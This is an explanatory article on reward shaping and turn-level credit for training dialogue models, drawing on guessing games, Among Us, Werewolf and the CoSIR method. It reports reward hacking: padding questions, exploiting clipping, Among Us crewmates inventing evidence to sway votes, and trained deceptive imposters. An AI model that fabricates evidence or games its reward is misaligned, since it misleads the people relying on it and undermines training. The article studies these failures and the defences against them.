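The potential of each intermediate state appears twice in the sum, with a plus sign when the conversation reaches the state and a minus sign when it moves on. Both terms carry the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel. If the designer also sets the potential of the end state to zero, the new return differs from the original only by $-\Phi(s_1)$. This term depends only on how the conversation started, so no utterance can affect it. Every policy's average return therefore shifts by the same amount, and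 the best policy does not change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, potential differences are the only additions certain to leave the best policies unchanged, apart from rescaling the reward. The designer may have more freedom in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that keep the best policies the same in a given task.

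In the restaurant example, the potential could be the probability that the assistant assigns to the user's true need. Suppose the assistant starts with four equally likely possibilities: no restriction, a vegetarian diet, a fish allergy and a shellfish allergy. The user has a shellfish allergy, so the potential starts at 0.25. With $\gamma=1$, a four-turn conversation might go as follows.

| Turn | What happens | Potential before | Potential after | Payment for the change | Payment for the level |
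|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant asks about diet and hears of an allergy | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Assistant asks about a window seat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Assistant asks which food and hears "seafood" | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Assistant books and the conversation ends | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Total | | | | −0.25 | 1.8 |

The rewards for changes in belief add up to minus the initial belief, as the proof requires. The last column shows a different scheme, in which the reward after every turn until the booking is the belief itself. Under this scheme, the pointless question about the window seat gets as much reward as the first question about diet. Another pointless question before the booking would add 0.8, almost as much as the reward of 1 for a safe dinner.

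Rewarding the level of the belief also penalises efficiency. If the assistant had immediately asked which foods the guests can't eat and had heard "shellfish", the belief would have risen from 0.25 to 1 in a single turn. The total reward would have been 1, compared with 1.8 for the slower conversation. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that conversations grew longer when they trained a model with this kind of reward.

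### The closing payment

A designer may be tempted to leave out the final deduction of 0.8, because it seems strange to penalise the booking. Without the deduction, the added rewards sum to the final belief minus the initial one, which is 0.55 in the example. Training then maximises the success of the dinner plus the assistant's final knowledge of the user, which is a new objective.

The two objectives can favour different assistants. Suppose one assistant asks a single question and chooses a restaurant that suits almost any diet. It ends with a belief of 0.6 on average and succeeds 90% of the time. Another keeps asking until its belief is 1, but by then the suitable tables are often gone, and it succeeds 65% of the time. Without the closing term, which subtracts the final belief, the first assistant's average reward is $0.90+0.6-0.25=1.25$ and the second's is $0.65+1-0.25=1.40$. With the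 closing term, the averages are 0.65 and 0.40, so the assistant that succeeds more often gets the higher reward.

Grześ gives a starker example with two possible end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Unless the designer sets both potentials to zero, the first yields a higher total reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ also notes that a cut-off after a fixed number of steps counts as an end state. Dialogue training usually has such a turn limit, so the potential has to be set to zero for conversations that run out of turns as well as for those that finish.

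Discounting makes the end term negligible only in very long episodes. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten turns, $\gamma^T$ is still about 0.90. Proofs that assume an endless conversation are therefore of little use for short dialogues.

The distortion from omitting the closing shaping reward is limited. Average final beliefs can differ by at most 1 between two policies, so if the designer multiplies the shaping rewards by 0.1, they can't outweigh a difference of more than 10 percentage points in success rate. Rewarding the level of the belief has no such limit on distortion unless the number of turns is limited. Rewarding changes in the logarithm of the belief also has no such limit, because the logarithm falls without bound as the belief approaches zero.

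Some designers may want the new objective. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, study problems in which reducing uncertainty is part of the goal. A medical interview might be one. The designer then has to decide how much weight to give knowledge relative to the outcome, because the shaping theorem doesn't determine this.

### Clipping, normalising and looking one turn ahead

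The proof depends on exact cancellation, which several common steps in training language models disrupt. One is *clipping*, which replaces rewards outside some range with the nearest permitted value. If the designer replaces all negative rewards with zero, the assistant earns 0.3 twice when the belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and up to 0.8 again. The assistant could earn extra reward by raising doubts and then settling them, just as the bicycle did by riding in circles. An upper limit of 0.3 causes a different problem, because one question that takes the belief from 0.25 to 0.8 then earns only 0.3, while the two useful questions in the table together earn 0.55.

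Normalisation in GRPO can also break the cancellation. Suppose half of the conversations in a group raise the belief by 0.40 at turn 1 and by 0.01 at turn 2, and the other half raise it by 0 and then 0.03. If the algorithm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation separately at each turn, the first half receive rewards of $+1$ and $-1$, and the second half receive $-1$ and $+1$. Both pairs sum to zero, although the belief rose by 0.41 in the first half and 0.03 in the second.

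The developer can avoid this by summing each conversation's rewards before normalising. But all the conversations in a group start from the same prompt, and if they also share the same hidden need, correct shaping lowers every total by the same $\Phi(s_1)$. Subtracting the group's mean then removes the shift, so shaping has no effect on training.

A policy-gradient method that gives each utterance its own return does respond to shaping, but only in a limited way. With a closing potential of zero, the proof applied from turn $t$ onwards gives a shaped return of

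$$G'_t=G_t-\Phi(s_t).$$

Shaping therefore has the same effect as a baseline. If the dinner in the example succeeds, the four utterances have shaped returns of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. If it fails, the returns are $-0.25$, $-0.5$, $-0.5$ and $-0.8$. Shaping can reduce noise, as a critic does, but on average the good question gets no more credit than it would from the final reward alone.

To credit a question sooner, the algorithm can't wait for the rest of the conversation. In the extreme case it optimises each turn alone, so the first question is credited only with its immediate reward of $+0.25$. This gives a clear and quick signal, but it can favour the wrong utterance. Suppose the belief is 0.5 and the assistant can either ask which cuisine the guests like, which raises the belief to 0.6, or ask for permission to look at earlier bookings. The request for permission reveals nothing by itself,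 but the bookings would raise the belief to 1 on the next turn. An algorithm that optimises each turn alone selects the question about cuisine, because its immediate reward is 0.1 and the reward for requesting permission is 0.

The potential may also change during training, for instance if the developer keeps improving the model that estimates the belief. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, note that earlier proofs assume a fixed potential. The sum still telescopes if the program stores the potential it calculates on reaching a state and reuses that number on leaving. If it recalculates the old potential with a newer model, the two terms no longer cancel.

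### The ideal potential

A model that looks only one turn ahead still picks the best utterance if the potential is the *optimal value function* $V^*(s)$, the average return from a state under the best policy. In the earlier booking example, asking about diet leads to a safe dinner 90% of the time and guessing 60% of the time. The best policy asks, so the value before the choice is 0.9. Asking therefore gets an added reward of $0.9-0.9=0$ on average, and guessing gets $0.6-0.9=-0.3$. In every state, the best utterance gets zero on average, including any original reward, and every worse utterance gets less.

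A designer who knew $V^*$ would hardly need to train the model, because the model could choose whichever utterance led to the highest value. In practice, designers use a guess at $V^*$ as the potential. Klassen describes two guesses from the experiments of Ng and colleagues. In a grid where each attempted move earns a reward of −1 and succeeds 80% of the time, they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, where the program had to collect four flags in order, they based the potential on how many flags it already had. The designer of a booking assistant could similarly base the potential on how many details are still missing.

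Belief in the true need is a rougher guess at the value. If an assistant is certain about the shellfish allergy but no suitable restaurant in town is open, the belief is 1 and the value is 0.

Estimates of progress can also be systematically wrong. Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, trained small classifiers to judge from a language model's internal activations whether a step in a task was correct. They tested the classifiers on histories that contained an earlier error, using wrong steps that fitted the history and right steps that contradicted it. The classifiers performed at or below chance. If a belief estimator had the same bias, the potential might fall when the assistant corrected its assumption that nobody has an allergy. That loss cancels out later in a correctly shaped return, but if training used each turn's reward alone, the loss would teach the assistant not to correct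 itself.

Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used $V^*$ as the potential on the simple task of moving from one corner of a 25-by-25 grid to the opposite one. They trained with *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of the return for every action in every state and updates it after each step. When the estimates all started at 1, or all at −1, the program had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it found one quickly.

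The starting estimates matter because the best action earns a shaped reward of zero. If they are too high, the untried actions look better than the best one, and the program has to try them all. If they are too low, the first action it tries may look good by comparison. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, had already proved that shaping in Q-learning is equivalent to adding the potential to the starting estimates, which leaves the learner's goal unchanged.

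Discounting can also mislead a learner early in training. Müller and Kudenko show that the added reward for a small improvement can be negative when the potential is positive and $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, raising the belief from 0.8 to 0.85 gives an added reward of $0.9\times0.85-0.8=-0.035$. The complete return is still correct, but a learner that has seen only this reward would treat a useful question as a mistake.

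The theorem covers only how policies rank by their true average return. A developer who trains a language model for dialogue on a limited number of conversations gets whichever policy the training has reached when it ends, and shaping can make that policy better or worse.

### Hidden needs and several learners

The potentials still cancel when the assistant can't observe the user's true need, because the need stays the same throughout the conversation. A potential that depends on it therefore has the same value when the conversation reaches a state as when it leaves that state. To calculate the added reward, the training program must have access to the need, which is easy with a simulated user and usually impossible with a real one.

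In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) extended shaping to potentials defined on beliefs in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). They studied planning, in which the program knows how the task works and searches a few steps ahead before each action. In their test, a simulated robot had to check rocks of unknown quality, sample only the good ones and then leave the area. It gained 10 points for each good rock it sampled and for leaving, and lost 10 for each bad rock it sampled.

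With a short search, the robot without shaping rewards tended to leave as soon as it could, which resembles an assistant that books before asking. Eck and colleagues got the best results from a potential that favoured becoming certain about all the rocks before leaving. They deliberately used a nonzero potential at the end of the search to stand in for rewards further ahead. Grześ notes that, in a later theorem by Eck and colleagues for such limited searches, shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only as the search depth approaches infinity.

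In self-play, both speakers learn at once, so there may be no single best policy for either. The usual goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no speaker can do better by changing policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. With the other speaker's policy fixed, shaping shifts all of a speaker's returns by the same amount, so that speaker's best responses stay the same. The potential must still be zero at the end, because Grześ shows that a non-zero final potential can create a new equilibrium.

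But shaping can affect *which* equilibrium the learners reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game where one player first chooses between a safe option worth 9 points and a risky one. After the risky choice, the players get 10 points if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. Without shaping, pairs of learners coordinated to get the 10 points 72% of the time. A potential that favoured coordination raised this to 100%. One that favoured mismatched actions lowered it to 0%, and the players chose the safe 9 points, which is also an equilibrium. When the researchers rewarded mismatches with bonuses that were not potential differences, the players learned to mismatch and lose 10 points.

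Similarly, a simulated diner and a booking clerk might settle into a habit where the diner volunteers every requirement, or one where the clerk asks. If both habits are equilibria, adding a shaping reward for the clerk's questions could determine which one develops. A clerk that learned to rely on diners volunteering their requirements would do badly with real diners who don't mention their allergies.

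### Turning scores into credit

A *score* measures how well the dialogue stands after an utterance, while *credit* measures what the utterance contributed. In the table, the score after the window-seat question is 0.5, the same as after the first question, but the window-seat question contributed nothing. Rewarding changes in potential is one way to turn scores into credit.

Liao, Chen and Tang (2026), in *TCPO*, compare several such conversions. They trained models to solve mathematics and programming problems over a few turns, with an automatic checker scoring the answer after each turn. Their method first compares each score with the best earlier score and rewards any improvement. It also rewards a turn that keeps a correct answer correct, and penalises a turn that makes a correct answer wrong.

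Some turns bring no immediate improvement but prepare a later one. For these, the method takes the best score that followed and subtracts the average for comparable turns in other attempts at the same problem. For the responses to which the model assigned the lowest probability, the method also returns to the same point, generates eight alternatives and compares their scores with the original's. The table gives the share of problems that one 8-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

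| What training paid for | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the whole attempt | 56.6% | 27.9% |
| Score after each turn | 59.0% | 30.3% |
| Change since the previous turn | 59.8% | 30.4% |
| Comparison with the best earlier score | 62.2% | 31.5% |
| The same, plus credit for later improvements | 63.4% | 31.7% |
| Full method, with alternatives | 65.2% | 32.2% |

In mathematics, scoring every turn accounts for 2.4 points of the 8.6-point gain, and converting the scores into credit accounts for the other 6.2. In programming, the two steps account for 2.4 and 1.9 points. Simple differences were barely better than raw scores, with a gap in mathematics of 0.8 points, or four of the 500 test problems.

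Raw scores may have done so well because every training attempt ran for a fixed number of turns, three in mathematics and five in programming, so the model couldn't earn more reward by delaying. Liao and colleagues also normalised the rewards separately at each turn in all the turn-level variants, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The experiment shows which signals worked in training, but it doesn't test the theorem.

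The comparison with alternatives comes closest to measuring an advantage, because everything before the turn is the same. The full method tests at most five turns per mathematics problem, so the choice of turns mattered. Testing the same number of randomly selected turns left the mathematics result at 63.4%. Testing every eligible turn raised it to 66.8%, but training took 11% longer than with no alternatives.

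In a conversation, such a comparison would mean returning to the same point in the transcript, asking a different question and letting the user answer again. A developer can do this with a simulated user, but a real user would remember the first question.

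## Experiments in games where the hidden answer is known

In a guessing game, the developer knows the answer the players are looking for, so after every message a program can measure how much closer they have come to it and reward the speaker accordingly. Researchers first tried this with small neural networks that talked about pictures, and later with language models.

### Guessing a picture

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed a game for two programs. The questioner, Q-BOT, gets a one-sentence caption of a photograph that it can't see, and the answerer, A-BOT, gets the photograph. They exchange ten questions and answers. After each round, Q-BOT predicts a list of numbers that describes the photograph's content. If $\hat y_t$ is the prediction after round $t$, $y$ the true description and $\ell$ the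 distance between them, both programs receive the reward

$$r_t=\ell(\hat y_{t-1},y)-\ell(\hat y_t,y).$$

An exchange gets a positive reward if it brings the prediction closer to the truth and a negative reward if it misleads. The rewards in a conversation add up to the total improvement in the prediction, which is the objective of the game. But Das and colleagues found that this total didn't distinguish good exchanges from bad ones, so they credited each exchange only with its own reward, which means that a question that only prepares for a better one gets no reward.

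Both programs had first learned to imitate human conversations about pictures. To test them, the researchers ranked about 9,500 photographs by how well they matched Q-BOT's prediction. After ten rounds, reinforcement learning had improved the percentile rank of the correct photograph by over 3% compared with imitation alone. This doesn't show how much the per-round reward contributed, because the comparison didn't include training with a single reward at the end.

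In *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) found that the guesses stopped improving after a few rounds and then got worse. One cause was that Q-BOT repeated questions. In ten rounds, the rewarded Q-BOT asked an average of 6.70 different questions, hardly more than the 6.57 of a Q-BOT trained only by imitation. A repeated question usually doesn't change the prediction, so its reward is near zero and training barely changes the probability of asking it again. The researchers added a training term that made Q-BOT's internal states differ more from one round to the next. The number of different questions rose to 8.19 and the guesses improved, but A-BOT answered people's questions no better than the earlier version did.

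*Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019) more directly rewarded the gain from communicating. Two networks each saw half of an image and chose one of ten captions, once before exchanging messages and once after. The reward was the change in correctness, summed over both networks, and it led to a higher success rate than rewarding correct final choices. In principle, a network could exploit this reward by choosing a wrong caption first even when it can already identify the right one. It would earn 1 for then switching to the right caption, but nothing for choosing the right caption both times.

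### Finding the imposter in Among Us

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models in a text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates and one imposter move between rooms. The crewmates do tasks, while the imposter tries to kill them without being seen. When a player reports a body, each survivor sends two messages of at most 20 tokens, and then they all vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks, and they lose if only one of them is left.

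Winning or losing reveals little about a single message. A crewmate can vote for the right player and still lose, or vote for the wrong one and win because the others were right. Sarkar and colleagues therefore poll the crewmates before the discussion and after every message. The program asks each living crewmate's model whom it would vote for and records the probability of every answer. The polls don't affect the game. Adding up the probabilities for the true imposter $q$ gives

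$$B_t=\sum_{k\in C_t}\pi^k(q\mid\tau_t^k),$$

where $C_t$ is the set of living crewmates and $\tau_t^k$ is everything that crewmate $k$ has seen, heard and done so far. The crewmate who has just spoken receives the *speaking reward*

$$r_t^s=B_t-B_{t'},$$

where $t'$ is the time of the previous poll.

Suppose three crewmates are alive and assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 to the player who is actually the imposter. The third crewmate saw the murder and says so. If the other two probabilities rise to 0.5 and 0.6, the sum goes from 1.4 to 2.0 and the witness receives a reward of 0.6. If a message turns the others against an innocent player, the sum falls and the speaker loses reward.

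This reward is useful only if the listeners draw sensible conclusions from what they hear. Sarkar and colleagues therefore also train every learning crewmate with a *listening loss*,

$$L_{\text{L}}=-\log\pi(q\mid\tau_t),$$

which training tries to make as small as possible. The loss is 1.61 when the crewmate gives the true imposter a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. It requires no examples of human discussions, because the game program knows who the imposter is. Training on this loss alone raised the accuracy of the language model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, from 20% to 62%.

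The full method combines the listening loss and the speaking reward with the game's own rewards for winning and completing tasks. One crewmate stays *frozen*, meaning its weights keep their values from the listening training while its teammates learn. The teammates therefore have to cooperate with a partner that doesn't adapt to their habits.

### Listening mattered more than speaking

Crewmates trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained with reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards. They also won more than three times as often as an untrained model with over four times as many parameters. These tests used a fixed imposter that had not learned to counter the crewmates' strategy.

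The listening loss raised the win rate sharply, while the speaking reward added relatively little. Without the listening loss, the crewmates soon voted for every player with equal probability, even when training started from a model that had already learned to find the imposter. Sarkar and colleagues explain that the language model already tended to share its suspicions, so better listening made the existing messages more useful.

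The doubled win rate is weaker evidence for per-turn rewards than it first appears, because the listening loss trains the model directly on the correct answer and doesn't score utterances. The higher win rate does show that the crewmates learned very little about interpreting a discussion from the final reward.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained imposters and crewmates in turn, each against the latest version of the other. The imposter received the speaking reward with its sign reversed, so it was rewarded when the crewmates' beliefs moved away from the truth. It learned to copy the crewmates' way of speaking and to accuse whoever accused it, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes supported its claims. The crewmates' win rate still settled between 0.51 and 0.56 across three training runs, so their strategy did not depend on a naive opponent.

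### How the discussions went wrong

The crewmates often invented evidence. The speaking reward depends on whether listeners become more suspicious of the real imposter, so a false report that convinces them gets the same reward as a true one. In one game, Player Green claimed that Player Red had killed Player Blue. The body was Player Purple's, and Blue was alive and spoke next, also accusing Red. Red was the imposter, and the crewmates voted Red out. The win and any increase in the others' suspicion of Red would both have rewarded Green's false statement.

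Sarkar and colleagues report no fix for the invented evidence. They aren't sure whether their small model invented it because it failed to remember what it had seen, or whether larger models would do the same. They think the behaviour could be dangerous outside the game and name truthfulness as an important goal for future work.

In another failure, crewmates that all learned together sometimes produced only line breaks in the discussion. The imposter hadn't learned this convention, so it was the only one to speak, and the others voted it out. In a similar strategy, the crewmates all waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These strategies won almost every game at first, but they would fail if the imposter had learned them too, or if one of the crewmates hadn't. The rewards couldn't prevent this, because silence did help the crewmates identify the imposter. Freezing one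 crewmate's weights solved the problem, because that crewmate kept talking and moving around.

Training also damaged the models' language in two ways. During training, a penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the original language model. When Sarkar and colleagues gave this penalty too little weight, the models began producing random tokens within a few iterations and stopped improving, so the weight needed careful tuning. The models also began to use action tokens in discussions. These are special tokens the models produce to choose moves such as "go north", and reinforcement learning made them more probable everywhere. The researchers corrected this by also training the models to predict the game's next description of their surroundings, which preserved their ability to write ordinary text.

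### Reading other players and influencing them

Newer experiments also separate understanding other players from influencing them. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first trained models on six games with hidden roles or hidden knowledge, using only a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The results were unreliable. In Werewolf, for example, the average reward reached about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38.

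In the game Avalon, when wins and losses were the only reward, the Assassin improved steadily, while three other roles did not. The Assassin's side can still win at the end if the Assassin correctly names the player who is Merlin. A final reward can thus be enough when success depends mainly on one decision. The Assassin's messages also became much shorter, often just a brief agreement, because most of them had little effect on the result.

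Zhang and colleagues rewarded influence by having the other players vote on a proposed team before and after reading the trained player's message. The reward depended on whether the second vote had the desired result and how far the votes had shifted. The share of votes with the desired result rose for all five models, by 10.6% to 21.3%.

Influence is harmful when the speaker suspects the wrong person. In a Werewolf experiment that changed the instructions but not the weights, Qwen3-4B won 21% of its games with ordinary instructions. It won 12% when told to plan how to influence others, and 34% when also told to keep track of who might be a werewolf. Zhang and colleagues suggest that persuasive players who don't keep track of this spread their own mistakes.

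They then trained models in complete games with rewards for both skills. In six-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. However, the model being trained controlled every player on that side, so some of the improvement may come from habits that would not work with other partners. The Among Us crewmates developed their silent convention under similar conditions.

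### Calculating what a message is worth

In Among Us, the reward depends on a language model's beliefs, which a convincing lie can change. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents CoSIR, a training method that instead calculates what an ideal reasoner would believe and checks every statement against the facts.

The training game uses a table that rates four options on five attributes, such as safety. Each rating is −1 (poor), 0 (average) or +1 (good), and the option with the highest total is the best one. Two to four copies of the model each see part of the table. They take turns sending messages in ordinary English, and at the end each gives a private answer. In many of the games, the ratings that every copy can see favour a wrong option, so the copies have to share the ratings that only one of them can see.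 A fixed language model and a set of rules identify every rating that a message states or asks for, so the program can record what each copy has learned.

With 20 ratings and three possible values, there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, possible tables. The *Bayesian evaluator* is a program that treats all tables with a single best option as equally likely at first. For each agent $i$, it keeps only the tables that agree with $K_i$, the ratings the agent has seen or heard. The probability that option $y$ is best is then

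$$P(y\mid K_i)=\frac{\text{number of remaining tables in which } y \text{ is best}}{\text{number of remaining tables}}.$$

The program can calculate this exactly without listing the tables. It then computes the *team surprisal*,

$$\Phi=-\sum_i\log_2P(y^*\mid K_i),$$

where $y^*$ is the option that really is best. An agent contributes 2 bits if its information gives $y^*$ a probability of 1/4, 1 bit at 1/2 and nothing at certainty. The information value of a message is the amount by which it lowers $\Phi$.

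Suppose only Agent 1 knows that Option A, the best one, has a safety rating of +1. When Agent 1 shares this, the evaluator's probability for A doubles from 1/4 to 1/2 for Agent 2 and also for Agent 3. That removes 1 bit of surprisal per listener, so the message is worth 2 bits. Listeners randomly miss 30% of ordinary messages in this game, so the program multiplies the value by 0.7 and credits 1.4 bits. If the others already know the rating, the message is worth nothing.

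CoSIR's logarithmic reward gives relatively more credit than the Among Us reward for early clues that leave the listener far from certain. In the Among Us reward, a rise in one listener's probability from 1/4 to 1/2 adds 0.25 to $B_t$, and a rise from 1/2 to 1 adds 0.5. With the logarithm, each rise counts as one bit.

When a message contains several ratings, their combined value can differ from the sum of their individual values. Suppose two ratings are together worth 1.5 bits, and removing either one would reduce the value by 1 bit. Crediting each with 1 bit would give a total of 2 bits, more than they are worth together, so CoSIR scales each credit down to 0.75 bits. If scaling doesn't work, the program adds the ratings one at a time in every possible order and gives each rating its average contribution. For messages with more than six ratings, it uses a simpler approximation. The credit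 goes only to the tokens that state the rating, so a useful fact doesn't make the rest of the message more probable.

In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), Chaudhuri and Ghosh trained several speakers, who each see one view of a scene and send a single message to a listener. They compared two ways of estimating a message's contribution, removing it and replacing it with another message from the same speaker. Unlike replacement, removal also changes how many observers the listener thinks there are. How they assigned credit made more difference than any other choice in their training.

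### Rewards for asking and for using the answer

A question conveys no rating, so it can't lower the surprisal by itself. CoSIR rewards it for the reduction that would follow if the agent who has the rating answered truthfully. In the example, if Agent 2 asked for Option A's safety rating before Agent 1 mentioned it, the question would have a potential value of 2 bits. The program assigns the reward without waiting for a reply, so in the restaurant example, the question about dietary needs would earn its reward even if the diner ignored it.

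The program limits this value to 2 bits and multiplies it by the probability that the other agent will get another turn. It reduces the value to 30% if the asker has already received a report of the rating. An agent earns nothing for repeating its own question while that question is still waiting for an answer. The program subtracts 0.10 when an agent asks for a rating that it already has or that nobody has, or when it leaves someone else's answerable question unanswered.

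The reward for a question depends on an answer that the asker can't know. Two questions may look equally sensible, but the one whose answer happens to favour the best option gets a higher reward. This adds noise to training, but the model can still learn over many tables which kinds of questions tend to be useful.

CoSIR also rewards the use of information. In its private answer, each agent chooses an option and adds up the ratings it knows for each of the four options. The reward is the evaluator's probability for the chosen option plus the share of totals that are correct. If the agent's information gives Option B a probability of 0.7, choosing B adds 0.7 to the reward even if Option A is the best. The reward therefore favours good reasoning over lucky guesses, whereas the Among Us listening loss always trains the model towards the true answer, even when the evidence favours a different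 one.

### When the truth points the wrong way

A true statement can make the right answer look less likely. In a smaller table with two options and two attributes, Option A has ratings of −1 and +1 and Option B has −1 and 0, so A is best with a total of 0 against −1. A listener who knows none of the ratings gives A a probability of 1/2. If the listener hears only that A has a rating of −1, 21 possible tables with a single best option remain, and A is best in four of them. The probability falls to about 19%, and the surprisal rises from 1 bit to 2.4 bits. The probability returns to 1/2 when the listener hears A's other rating, and A becomes certain when the listener also hears that B has a −1.

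If CoSIR subtracted reward for every rise in surprisal, the model would learn to keep quiet about the weaknesses of the best option. The program therefore clips the negative information value of an honest statement to zero. Three other rules govern the rewards for statements:

- **Evidence:** a statement earns a positive reward only if it is true and the speaker has seen the rating or received a report of it. An invented rating earns nothing even if it happens to be right. This rule closes the loophole that rewarded invented evidence in Among Us.
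- **Fabrication penalty:** a fabricated rating costs an extra 0.04. Without this penalty, a harmless invention would cost no more than repeating a known fact.
- **Message cost:** every rating that an agent states costs 0.01, which discourages repetition.

The following table shows the resulting rewards for messages with a single rating. The changes in surprisal already include the factor of 0.7.

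| Statement | Reward |
|---|---|
| True, with evidence, lowers surprisal by 1.4 bits | +1.39 |
| True, with evidence, raises surprisal by 1 bit | −0.01 |
| True, but every listener already knows it | −0.01 |
| Faithful report of a false rating heard from someone else | −0.01 |
| Fabricated, but happens to lower surprisal | −0.05 |
| Fabricated, raises surprisal by 1 bit | −1.05 |

Clipping breaks the cancellation here, as it does in potential-based shaping, so the rewards can add up to more than the team has gained. Suppose one listener's surprisal starts at 2 bits, rises to 3 after a true but discouraging rating and falls to 1 after the next rating. Ignoring the small penalties and the factor of 0.7, the clipped rewards are 0 for the first rating and 2 bits for the second, a total of 2 bits for a net gain of 1.

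Speakers could therefore earn more by giving bad ratings first. In the table with two options, the same three ratings always take the surprisal from 1 bit to 0. If they arrive in separate messages in the order described above, the clipped rewards total 2.4 bits. If A's good rating comes before its bad one, the total is 1.7 bits. The order within a single message makes no difference, because the evaluator scores the ratings together. Clipping can still give too much reward in that case. If A's two ratings arrive in one message, the surprisal stays at 1 bit, but the speaker earns about 0.7 bits.

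CoSIR's training algorithm gives the model little reason to exploit this. It credits each statement only with that statement's own reward, so a discouraging rating gets no credit for making the next one more valuable. An algorithm that counted all later rewards would reinforce the trick. The possible gain is also limited, because hearing a rating again is worth nothing to a listener who already knows it. To prevent an agent from getting around that limit by stating a false rating and then correcting it, the program values the correction as if the agent had never made the false statement.

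### Comparison with a final reward

Chen and colleagues trained three small models through self-play. At every turn, each model generated 16 possible messages. The program scored all of them and picked one at random to continue the conversation. Because the models rarely asked useful questions at first, the researchers added a few examples of good requests.

For comparison, they trained the same models with Outcome-RL, which uses the same game and examples but rewards only the team's final result. They then tested all the models on seven other collaboration tasks, such as combining private facts to reach a decision or solving mathematical problems in conversation. The table shows the sum of the seven scores, each out of 100.

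| Model | Before training | Outcome-RL | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.60 | 363.72 | 384.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.17 | 334.92 | 357.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 208.02 | 211.08 | 235.94 |

For Qwen3-8B, CoSIR's total lead over Outcome-RL was 20.72 points, or about three points per task. Its largest lead was on HiddenBench, where each agent holds private facts that the team needs for its decision. CoSIR scored 75.0 there, compared with 67.3 for Outcome-RL and 64.2 before training. On SILO-BENCH, where agents compute a result from data divided among them, the two methods were almost level at 68.9 and 68.3. With Gemma, Outcome-RL was slightly ahead on HiddenBench.

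The comparison favours detailed rewards, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their timing. CoSIR scores 16 messages at every speaking turn and also grades the private choices and calculations, while Outcome-RL gives each conversation one reward. Training ran for three rounds of 60 games, so Outcome-RL had only about 180 rewards to learn from. Since a final reward needs many conversations to average out the noise, Outcome-RL might have come closer to CoSIR's performance with more games. CoSIR's advantage is still useful if conversations are hard to generate in large numbers.

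### What changed in the conversations

After CoSIR training, Qwen3-8B's agents disclosed more of the facts that only they knew. On HiddenBench, the share they disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3%, and the share they disclosed in their first message rose from 61.1% to 69.0%. In one test, a team had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies. Before training, two agents never mentioned that one warehouse had lost its generator and that another was the only one with a full staff. The team chose a third warehouse, which had lost half its roof. After training, the agents mentioned both facts in the first round, and the team chose the fully staffed warehouse.

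Chen and colleagues also used a judge model to check all three trained models' conversations on three of the tasks for known types of failure.

| Failure | Before training | After CoSIR |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring another agent's input | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| Proceeding without clarification | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 51.3% | 45.9% |
| Repeated steps | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| Withholding information | 18.5% | 18.7% |
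| Not knowing when to stop | 18.5% | 22.4% |

The first three failures became less common, but repetition did not, even though training penalized every repeated rating. The penalty is only 0.01 and applies to ratings in a table, which may be too narrow to teach a general habit of brevity. The judge also found no reduction in withheld information, even though the agents disclosed more facts. The disclosure figure counts the private facts the agents stated, while the judge decides whether a whole conversation contains any withholding, so a team can share more facts and still leave out one that matters.

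The average number of failure types per conversation fell only from 3.29 to 3.20. Scores on separate tests of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following changed by less than one percentage point, so the training did little harm to the models' other abilities.

### Someone has to know the answer

All these rewards depend on a program that has the correct answer. Das and colleagues could use any photograph, because the answer comes from the photograph itself. In Among Us, the program assigns the imposter's role, and in CoSIR it generates the table. Sarkar and colleagues note that a designer must choose what the players should predict for each new task. CoSIR also requires an evaluator that has every fact that could matter and calculates how each one affects the answer.

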